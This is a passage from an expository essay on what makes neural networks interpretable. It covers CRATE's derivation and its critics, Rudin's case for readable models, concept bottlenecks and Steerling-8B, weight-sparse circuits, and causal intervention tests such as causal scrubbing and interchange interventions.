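Subtracting $M(Z)$ corrects the direction of the step and raises accuracy by almost five percentage points. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the objective is worth pursuing. But their other results make it difficult to credit the derivation with CRATE's performance. Accuracy is higher with a table of random numbers than with the derived one, and higher still when the rows and columns of $U$ are exchanged, a change for which the derivation provides no reason. The free table gives the highest accuracy, although it also gives the network 5.71 million parameters instead of 3.94 million. Hu and colleagues think the free table "contaminates the framework and sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

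### Does training help or hurt the objective?

The two groups also measured what happens inside complete networks, and their results appear to conflict. Ma's group passed a thousand ImageNet images through trained CRATEs and recorded the rate $R^c$ after each compression step and the share of nonzero numbers after each sparsity step. Both usually fell from layer to layer, though the last layer was an exception for sparsity, which the group attributes to the classifier that follows it. An untrained network did much worse, and the measurements improved during training. The group concluded that CRATE learns to do what it was designed to do.

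Hu and colleagues trained CRATE and three of its variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the whole objective with its sign reversed, $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 + R^c - R$, so lower values are better. In networks with random weights, this quantity fell through roughly the first nine of the twelve layers and then rose. During training, it got worse at every layer in every version, except in the last few layers of the version with the derived table. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and throw away useful information, and that training partly undoes this.

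Both sets of measurements could be right, because Ma's group left out $R(Z)$, the term that rewards tokens for being spread out overall. If training lowers $R^c$ from 5 to 4 but also lowers $R$ from 10 to 6, compression within the subspaces improves while the saving $R - R^c$ shrinks from 5 to 2. The datasets and network sizes also differed, and both groups measured $R^c$ against subspaces that change during training, so values from before and after training are not strictly comparable. Still, the derivation starts from the full objective, and only Hu and colleagues measured it, so their result deserves more weight on whether training improves that objective, at least for small networks.

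Hu and colleagues also found evidence in the objective's favour. They trained 64 networks and compared each one's sparse rate reduction with its generalisation gap, which is how much worse it did on new images than on its training images. Among the narrower networks, better values tended to go with smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.445 on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the 22 other measures they tried did as well. Adding the objective to the training criterion also improved accuracy, but only from 86.67% to 86.79% for the standard CRATE on CIFAR-10. The objective may therefore capture something useful about these networks even though the layers don't optimise it in the way the derivation describes. They caution that their experiments were small and covered only the CRATE family.

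Ma's group describes CRATE in a book by Buchanan and colleagues, dated March 2026, but the sections on CRATE and its successors do not discuss the results of Hu and colleagues. The book again reports that compression and sparsity improve through the layers. A footnote acknowledges that the approximate inverse is meaningful only when the numbers in $Z$ are small, and proposes normalisation as the remedy. The book still defines the layer by $Z + M(Z)$, but keeps the factor $1 - \kappa$ when it derives a version of CRATE for text. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which applies CRATE to language, also uses a weighted form of the compression step in practice.

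### Successors and second derivations

Some later networks avoid the sign problem. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) starts from a different expression for the number of bits needed to record the tokens, which requires no inverse. The resulting layer subtracts a correction from each token, as a downhill step should, and weakens the directions in which a token's group has little extent. It also never compares tokens in pairs, so its running time grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically. Practice is again looser than theory, because the derivation assumes perpendicular directions that training does not enforce. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) unrolls another optimisation algorithm, ADMM, in place of CRATE's single gradient step.

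*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) keeps the plus sign but justifies it differently. It removes the sparsity step and treats attention as a way to remove noise. Its proof concerns artificial tokens, each of which lies mostly in one of several perpendicular subspaces, with a little noise from the others. For these tokens, every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor, which is greater than one. Addition works here because the layer strengthens the part of each token that lies in its own subspace and leaves the noise unchanged. The proof uses a modified form of attention that ignores any attention weight below a threshold of more than one half. Since the weights add up to one, each token can draw on at most one token, which under the proof's assumptions is itself. The theorem therefore does not cover how real networks combine information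 from different tokens, which is the main reason for having attention.

Nearly the same formula can be derived as compression, in which case the plus sign is a mistake, or as noise removal, in which case it is correct. A designer can use whichever derivation works. But nobody can tell from its formula alone what a trained layer is doing, because the formula is compatible with more than one purpose.

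### What the derivation leaves open

A derivation is supposed to show that the form of a layer follows from stated premises, so it explains the layer only as far as each line follows from the one before. CRATE's derivation explains a good part of its layer. It gives a reason why the layer should compare tokens, mix the similar ones, and then set small numbers to zero. It also opens the design to a kind of criticism that is rare for neural networks. Hu and colleagues could show that the compression step goes in the wrong direction only because Ma's group had stated what quantity the step was supposed to lower. Nobody could make the same objection to the attention step of an ordinary transformer, because its designers never specified such a quantity.

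The derivation does not describe what a particular network has learned. Suppose two copies of CRATE-Base were trained, one on correctly labelled photographs and one on photographs with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped. The derivation would apply equally to both, but they would give opposite answers to the same picture because their learned weights differ. If a user asked why one of them classified a photograph as a cat, the answer based on the derivation would be that the network compressed the tokens and made them sparse, which would be just as true if it had answered "dog".

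Even if every step of the derivation were exact and the working network used the derived table, the subspaces and dictionaries would still come from the training data. ReduNet is the clearest example because a formula also determines its weights. Knowing how to calculate those weights does not tell anyone which features of the digits they pick out, just as knowing the formula for an average does not tell anyone the average height of a class until they have measured the pupils.

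To find out what CRATE had learned, Ma's group had to examine trained networks, much as other researchers examine ordinary transformers. The group plotted the last layer's attention weights over the input images and saw that they picked out foreground objects, with different heads specialising in different types of object. Buchanan and colleagues interpret the later subspaces as representing nearly separate sets of concepts. This interpretation may well be right, and CRATE's design may have made the pattern easier to find, but it is a hypothesis about what particular parts of the network mean, and testing it requires examining those parts.

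## The view that readable parts are enough

Ma's group trained CRATE and then had to work out what its parts had learned. Other researchers try to fix what the parts mean before training, or at least to shape the network so that the meanings are easy to discover. By their standard, a network is white-box if a person can say what certain components mean and see how those components produce the output. The rest of the network can remain obscure, which is why the standard appeals to people who build large networks.

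### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defends building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it did everything the black box does, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone looking at a single explanation can't tell whether to believe it.

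Even a model that copies the predictions well can explain them wrongly. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data. The simple model could then predict the scores from a feature COMPAS ignores, much as Wiener's white boxes could imitate a circuit they did not resemble.

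Saliency maps have a different weakness. They mark the pixels that matter but don't show how the network uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the map for labeling a photograph a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for labeling it a flute.

Rudin's remedy is to restrict the model before training, so that the explanation consists of the same quantities that produce the prediction. Rudin rejects the usual objection that such models are less accurate, at least for data whose features are already meaningful. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but the ability to interpret the results let the team correct its data and improve the predictions significantly. Rudin also suspects that accurate, readable models exist for many problems. Limited data usually allows many different models with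 nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely at least one is readable.

This is a good argument against trusting a separate explanatory model, but its implications are less clear for a network in which only the last step is readable. Most of Rudin's examples are short lists of rules or small scoring systems, which need no further explanation. Images are harder, because a rule about a few individual pixels makes no sense. Rudin grants that interpretability has no clear definition for images, and proposes imitating human experts, who often explain what they see by pointing to parts of a picture.

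### Comparison with learned examples

ProtoPNet, an image classifier from Rudin's group, works on this principle. Its first layers are those of an ordinary image network, which turn each region of a photograph into a list of activations. The group adds a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that training has picked out as typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For each prototype $j$, the network finds the region of the new photograph that is most similar to it and records the similarity $s_j$. The score for a class is then a weighted sum,

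$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where the weights $w_j$ also come from training. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow's head, with weight 2, and 0.5 to its throat, with weight 1, the two prototypes add 2.3 to the score for that sparrow. The network can display each prototype next to the region that matched it, so a person sees that this head looks like that head. Rudin emphasises that these comparisons are the model's actual calculation. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which the group built them.

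The prototypes and the sum are readable, but each prototype is a patch selected in training with no verbal description of what it stands for, so the person looking at it has to decide what it shows. Rudin is careful about this when describing the sparrow, writing only that the top prototype "seems to be comparing" heads and that another seems to consider the abdomen and leg.

The similarity is harder to read, because the network learns it too. It measures how close two lists of activations are, and two regions can be close for a reason that a person would not guess. Rudin mentions a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A prototype containing the word would have exposed the mistake. But suppose that portable machines also produced slightly lower contrast and that the network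 relied on that instead. The prototype would then show two ordinary patches of lung side by side, and a doctor would reasonably conclude that the network had compared the tissue. The display can therefore show accurately which patches the network compared, even when the network's measure of similarity differs from a person's. To find out what the similarity depends on, someone would have to change the contrast, or some other property, and see whether the similarity falls. That test would still not explain the layers that produce the activations.

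### Concepts with names

Designers can reduce the guesswork by naming the concepts before training. In a concept bottleneck, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network first predicts a list of named concepts and then calculates its answer from the list alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design as

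$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

where $x$ is the input, $c$ the list of concept values and $y$ the answer. In the original version the second step, $\psi$, is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept added. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer, and training reduces the errors in both. People can check the concepts by comparing them with labels on new examples. The first step, $\phi$, is an ordinary network, and nobody can read how it arrives at the concepts.

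A more serious problem is that a concept's value is a number, which can carry more information than its label suggests. Suppose a network that identifies birds gives "red wings" the value 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for another, although both have red wings. A common measure of error, minus the logarithm of the value, is 0.11 for the first species and 0.01 for the second, so training does little to close the gap. If the second step multiplies this concept by 50, the difference of 0.09 becomes 4.5 points in the final score, which could easily change which species the network picks. That difference might encode something other than wing color, such as the shape of the beak.

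This is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues, who credit the idea to Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), give their own example, in which a component labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. A statement of how much this component contributed to the answer would be numerically correct, but anyone who relied on the label would misunderstand what had contributed.

Koh and colleagues dealt with the problem by training the two steps separately, with the second trained on the true concept labels instead of the predicted values. The second step then cannot learn to exploit the extra decimal places, but it also cannot use anything the designers left off the list of concepts. That may be acceptable for identifying birds, but nobody can list everything that matters in ordinary text.

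### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, the company behind the work of Madsen and colleagues, nevertheless built a language model, Steerling-8B, around named concepts and described it in August 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with blanks and filling them in over many steps.

The team found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so it made one, mostly with language models. One model wrote short descriptive tags for 44 million passages. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had the model name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller network then marked which concepts occurred in each of about 11 billion passages of training text. People designed this process but mostly did not choose the concepts, name them or label the examples.

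Immediately before the output, the model splits the vector $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a vector of its own, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over "unknown" concepts, which the model forms during training and which have no names. There are three times as many of these as named ones. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. The model then scores every possible token $y$ by multiplying the vector by a list of weights $W_y$, and because multiplication distributes over addition, the score splits in the same way:

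$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the token "oven" has a score of 3.0. The concept "baking" contributes 1.4 and the concept "kitchen equipment" contributes 0.9, leaving a residual of 0.7. The coverage, the share of the score that the concepts account for, is $(1.4 + 0.9)/3.0$, or 77%.

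The split is exact because the remainder makes up any difference. Subtracting two random vectors from $h$ would give a split that was just as exact. The three parts always add up to $h$, so by this formula anyone could delete the split from the finished model, calculate the scores directly from $h$, and get the same text. The concepts matter because the team randomly removed some of the remainder during training, which pushed the model to put most of the useful information into the concepts. Madsen and colleagues warn that if the remainder held most of that information instead, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

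They therefore require more than an exact split. In their definition, a model is inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, to within a stated tolerance, how the score will change when someone changes one of these quantities or an input.
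- Validity: training has prepared the model for such changes, so that a test does not push it into states it has never met.
- Interpretation: the description of each quantity is accurate about what the quantity encodes.
- Coverage: the quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation includes the size of the residual.

The definition is useful because it distinguishes an explanation that correctly describes the calculation from one that also means something to a person. Leakage, for example, violates interpretation even when nativeness, agreement and validity all hold.

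Steerling-8B achieves perfect agreement for changes at the split. If someone raises the contribution of "baking" by 0.5 and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "oven" rises by 0.5. But this follows from arithmetic and would be true of any such split. A more informative test is to add a concept's vector to the activations in earlier layers and let the rest of the calculation run. After the main stage of training, this failed for many of the rarer concepts, which never became active however strongly the team pushed them. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of validity, since training had not included such changes.

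After the model was trained further, partly on these changes, a language model acting as judge gave its text higher ratings. The rating for how strongly the intended concept appeared rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the rating for quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. So the concepts influence what the model writes, but adjusting them gives people only partial control over it.

### How much of Steerling-8B can people read?

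Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the sizes of the three terms in the score, regardless of their signs. After the further training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% on average. But this figure counts the unknown concepts along with the named ones, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read. If the 0.9 in the example had come from unknown concepts, the measure would still give 77%, although the only named concept would account for just 47%. The team could even have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but kept it because the model's performance suffered too much without it.

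Coverage also depends on the names being right. Shuffling the concepts' names after training would not change any contribution, so the contributions cannot reveal a wrong name. The team tested the names on people in two stages. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept, and asked nine people to name the concept from the words alone. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and rated them borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second stage, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

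| Source of the name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The concept's own name, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name or description | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that most of the tested names suit the passages, but it is not direct evidence about Steerling-8B, because the word lists come from the training text and would have been the same if nobody had trained the model. To test the model itself, the team identified the tokens that each concept's vector makes most likely and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

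That is a more relevant test, but it could easily miss leakage, because a concept can promote the right words and still carry other information. Early in training, the team often replaced the model's concept values with the true labels to guard against leakage, much as Koh and colleagues had done. The team had phased this out by the end of training, so the model relied entirely on its own values, as it must when people use it. Madsen and colleagues point out that under these conditions, training the model to predict text can push extra information into the concepts. None of their four main measures of interpretability tests directly for this leakage.

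It is also uncertain how much the concepts reduce performance. Across seven standard tests, the base model averages 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The instruction-following version is further behind, scoring 33.6% on six tests against an average of 45.4% for five other models. The models also differ in their training data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts. In a better-controlled comparison, the team trained much smaller models with and without the concepts, and concluded that the reduction in performance is small and does not grow with scale.

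Most of the model remains unread. The layer that handles concepts contains about 4% of the parameters, and the rest of the network determines which concepts are active. If "baking" became active in a sentence about banking, a reader could see that it had raised the score for "oven" but not why it was active. The model can also score the input tokens by their influence and retrieve similar passages from the training data, which may provide clues about the cause. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency", and they don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

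### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took almost the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They removed most of the network's connections without naming anything in advance, and hoped that people could then work out what the remaining parts meant.

In an ordinary transformer, the neurons (the units of the feed-forward step) tend to activate in patterns that don't match any recognisable concept. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network approximates a much larger and tidier network by using each neuron for several purposes. This is harder to do when each neuron has only a few connections, and spreading one concept over many neurons is also less useful.

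Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a pruning procedure looked for the smallest set of components that could still do it. The procedure ablates a component, or removes its effect, by fixing its activation at its average value. The remaining components form the circuit for that task. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

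One circuit, with only 12 components and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value makes the matching mark more likely.

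Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. The model could still do the tasks when they ablated everything outside the circuit, and did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. They also used their explanation of one circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is more impressive than the ablations because the researchers learned something about the whole network that they had not used to find the circuit.

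In this case people assigned the meanings, and they did so slowly, with Gao and colleagues spending about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of these components are also active in other contexts for other reasons. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced them without knowing the task.

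Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models, and would rather use them to study mechanisms that dense models may share. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes the need to train special models as a downside that the team accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean.

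### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But some of them did not accurately describe how the model worked.

Drori first ran the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, so that any circuit it found could not reflect anything sensible in the model. In the ordinary task, the model reads a phrase containing a name and continues with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure still found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task was easier, needing only about 10 components, but it is worrying that the procedure could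 find a circuit for the nonsense task at all.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", referring to the first person. In every example that Drori used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it cannot simply have been using the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original examples. Many of these got the same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong, which shows that they used a method the model did not, even though they were small and accurate on the original task.

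These results show that a circuit can be small, readable and good at its task without being the one the model uses. They do not directly refute Gao and colleagues, however. Drori set ablated components to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori also blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The finding about long lists is safer than most because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the complete model.

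### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study the weights individually, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied samples of nonzero weights from four models this way. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the rule is that the current word is "import" or "from".

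To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. If $L_0$ is the normal prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $L_f$ the error when the weight is present only where the rule applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and that restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.01. The recovery is 0.9. If the rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should help little. If that lowers the error only to 2.09, the reverse recovery is 0.1. They counted a weight as interpretable if the recovery was at least 0.75, the reverse recovery was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. They also tested each rule on ten new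 samples and required it to succeed reliably, to make sure that the language model had not just described one sample of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes a difference here. The two models from Drori have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories, yet the sparse one has about six times the share of weights with reliable rules. The percentages may be underestimates, because most of the rules use only a few neighbouring words and could not express, for instance, that a word refers to a person. But the rules describe only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that this leaves open what the weight computes, so someone could know that a weight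 matters at the word "import" without knowing what it does there.

They also suggest that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, since a weight of zero contributes nothing and needs no further account. That is true, but it's a poor measure of how readable a network is, because adding more zeros would raise the figure without making the network easier to understand. For someone who wants to know how the model reached a particular output, the relevant figure is the 15%, because only the nonzero weights affect that output.

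## The view that an explanation must survive interventions

Drori's experiments showed that a small, readable circuit can do a task by a method the full model doesn't use. Because of problems like this, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, hold explanations to a stricter standard. They accept an explanation of how a network works only if changing the network's parts has the effects the explanation predicts.

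Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that neural networks suit intervention experiments unusually well because they are completely closed and controlled systems. Access to the weights makes these experiments possible, but by this standard a network counts as transparent only if someone can also predict the results.

### Information the network does not use

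Researchers often find out what activations stand for by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Casper and colleagues' classifier for political pandering is a probe. Its failure would be informative, but success is harder to interpret because the network may not use the information that the probe has found.

Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It has three units and one output:

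$$u_1 = x + y, \qquad u_2 = x + y + z, \qquad u_3 = z, \qquad \text{output} = 0\,u_1 + 1\,u_2 + 0\,u_3$$

For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The output weight of $u_1$ is zero, so replacing its 3 with 100 would leave the output at 6. Yet a probe on $u_1$ would recover $x + y$ perfectly for every input, and a researcher might wrongly conclude from this that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

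They found a similar gap in BERT, a language model they trained further to judge how two sentences are logically related, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One step in this task is to work out the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Using probes, they found this relation at nearly every place they examined in the network. But when they changed the activations, only a few of those places affected the answer as that step should.

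### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation. Gao and colleagues ablated components by fixing them at their average value, and Drori set them to zero. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that both methods can mislead. Researchers who ablate a component usually want to know whether it carries information that matters for the task, not whether the network could do without it. Suppose a component always has a value close to 5 and the later layers have adapted to that. It carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero could ruin the output. Using the average can cause a similar problem. If a component is always either −1 or 1, its average may be 0, a value the later layers have never received.

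Redwood Research therefore prefers resampling ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. The inserted value is one the network normally produces, but it doesn't depend on the current input. If the network still does the task, it probably didn't need the component's information about that input.

Even a good ablation shows only that a component matters, not what it does, as Jonas and Kording found with their transistors. Activation patching gives more information because the researcher chooses the input that the replacement activation comes from. For example, a researcher could run a model on "The capital of France is" and replace one activation with the corresponding one from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two countries.

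Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary, because other pathways may do the same job. Patching therefore does not justify calling the component "the" mechanism.

### Adding three numbers

An interchange intervention also copies an activation from one run into another, but the researcher first uses a hypothesis to predict the exact output. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that correctly adds three numbers has a unit that holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the unit should hold 9. If the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but inserts the unit's value from (4, 5, 6), the network should add 9 to the remaining 3 and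 output 12.

A rival hypothesis is that the unit holds only the second number, while the first reaches the output by another route. The insertion would then replace 2 with 5, and the output would be 1 + 5 + 3, or 9. Under both hypotheses, the network gives 6 for the first input and 15 for the second, so ordinary queries cannot distinguish them. After the intervention, an output of 12 would refute the rival hypothesis, 9 would refute the original, and 6 would suggest that the unit has no effect, like $u_1$ in the earlier network.

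The general idea is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theory of how an intelligible algorithm can be a faithful simplification of a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To say which interventions match, researchers need an alignment map, a function that says which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. In the example it links the unit, $L$, to the variable $S = x + y$. If $N$ is the network and $C$ the algorithm, the hypothesis requires

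$$N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C_{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the network's output on $a$ when the unit takes its value from $a'$, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the same exchange. The share of pairs for which the two sides agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

The original hypothesis would score 10% even if the rival hypothesis were true and the inputs were random digits from 0 to 9, because the two make the same prediction whenever both inputs begin with the same digit. A score of 90% could come from small errors scattered over all kinds of sums, or from an explanation that is always wrong about large sums. For example, if the unit cannot go above 14, the insertions fail for every pair of digits that adds up to 15 or more. Ten of the hundred possible pairs do, so the score is 90%.

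A network can give every correct answer without following the algorithm proposed to explain it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that is right on all four input combinations but matches the proposed algorithm in only 26 of 32 interventions (81.25%).

In practice, a variable rarely has its own unit. Write $s$ for $x + y$, and suppose that one unit holds $0.6s + 0.8z$ and another holds $0.8s - 0.6z$. Then 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals $s$. For (1, 2, 3), the units hold 4.2 and 0.6, which gives 2.52 + 0.48 = 3. To insert the sum from (4, 5, 6) while keeping $z$ unchanged, a researcher would set the units to 7.8 and 5.4. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows alignment maps that rotate the activations in this way,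 but still describes perfect scores as unlikely for networks that have learned complex tasks.

Geiger and colleagues' results for BERT were partial too. They took 1,000 examples, tried the exchange on all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every exchange worked. They found a sizeable set for almost every step of the proposed algorithm, but they say that their explanation holds only within those sets. They may also have missed some structure, because they could search only some of the possible locations.

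A high score means less when the hypothesis is vague. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several hypotheses on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers. The hypothesis that the model adds all three at once scored perfectly at every layer. But its only intermediate value is the final sum, so it doesn't specify which two numbers the model might add first.

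### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits in the same run. Suppose again that a unit holds the sum of the first two numbers. Then replacing its value on (4, 5, 6) with its value on (2, 7, 1) should leave the output at 15, because the first two numbers add up to 9 in both inputs. If the unit held only the second number, the output would rise to 17. The method also replaces every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value from a random input. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so the test is harder to pass.

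Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets in a sequence are balanced. The team had already worked out which three attention heads mattered and what each one did. On a scale where the normal model scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%, a hypothesis about which heads matter and how two of them work scored 88%. Adding an account of the third head lowered the score to 72%. The team concluded that its explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

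A popular explanation of induction did worse under this method. In induction, a model predicts "Curie" when "Marie" reappears after an earlier "Marie Curie". The explanation says that an attention head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. This preserved only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team revised the explanation to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some other routes for the information.

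### The network that learned modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) applied the standard to an entire network. They trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these pairs but got most of the others wrong. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it begin to get nearly all of them right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

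To find out what the network had learned, the team broke down its weights and activations into waves of different frequencies. Almost everything depended on just five of them, and this suggested an algorithm that works with angles. For each frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network places each number on a circle, storing $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ likewise. It then finds the position of the sum by trigonometry:

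$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Going once round the circle takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

and adds up the scores for all five frequencies. The correct answer gets the maximum of 1 each time.

One frequency would not be enough to single out the correct answer. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. But with $k = 35$ it scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

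The team checked this account by altering the network and measuring its prediction error. Guessing uniformly would give an error of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Error |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that give the position of $a+b$ on the five circles | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
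| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten combinations of neuron activations (a sine and a cosine per frequency) that the algorithm needs | 5.27 |

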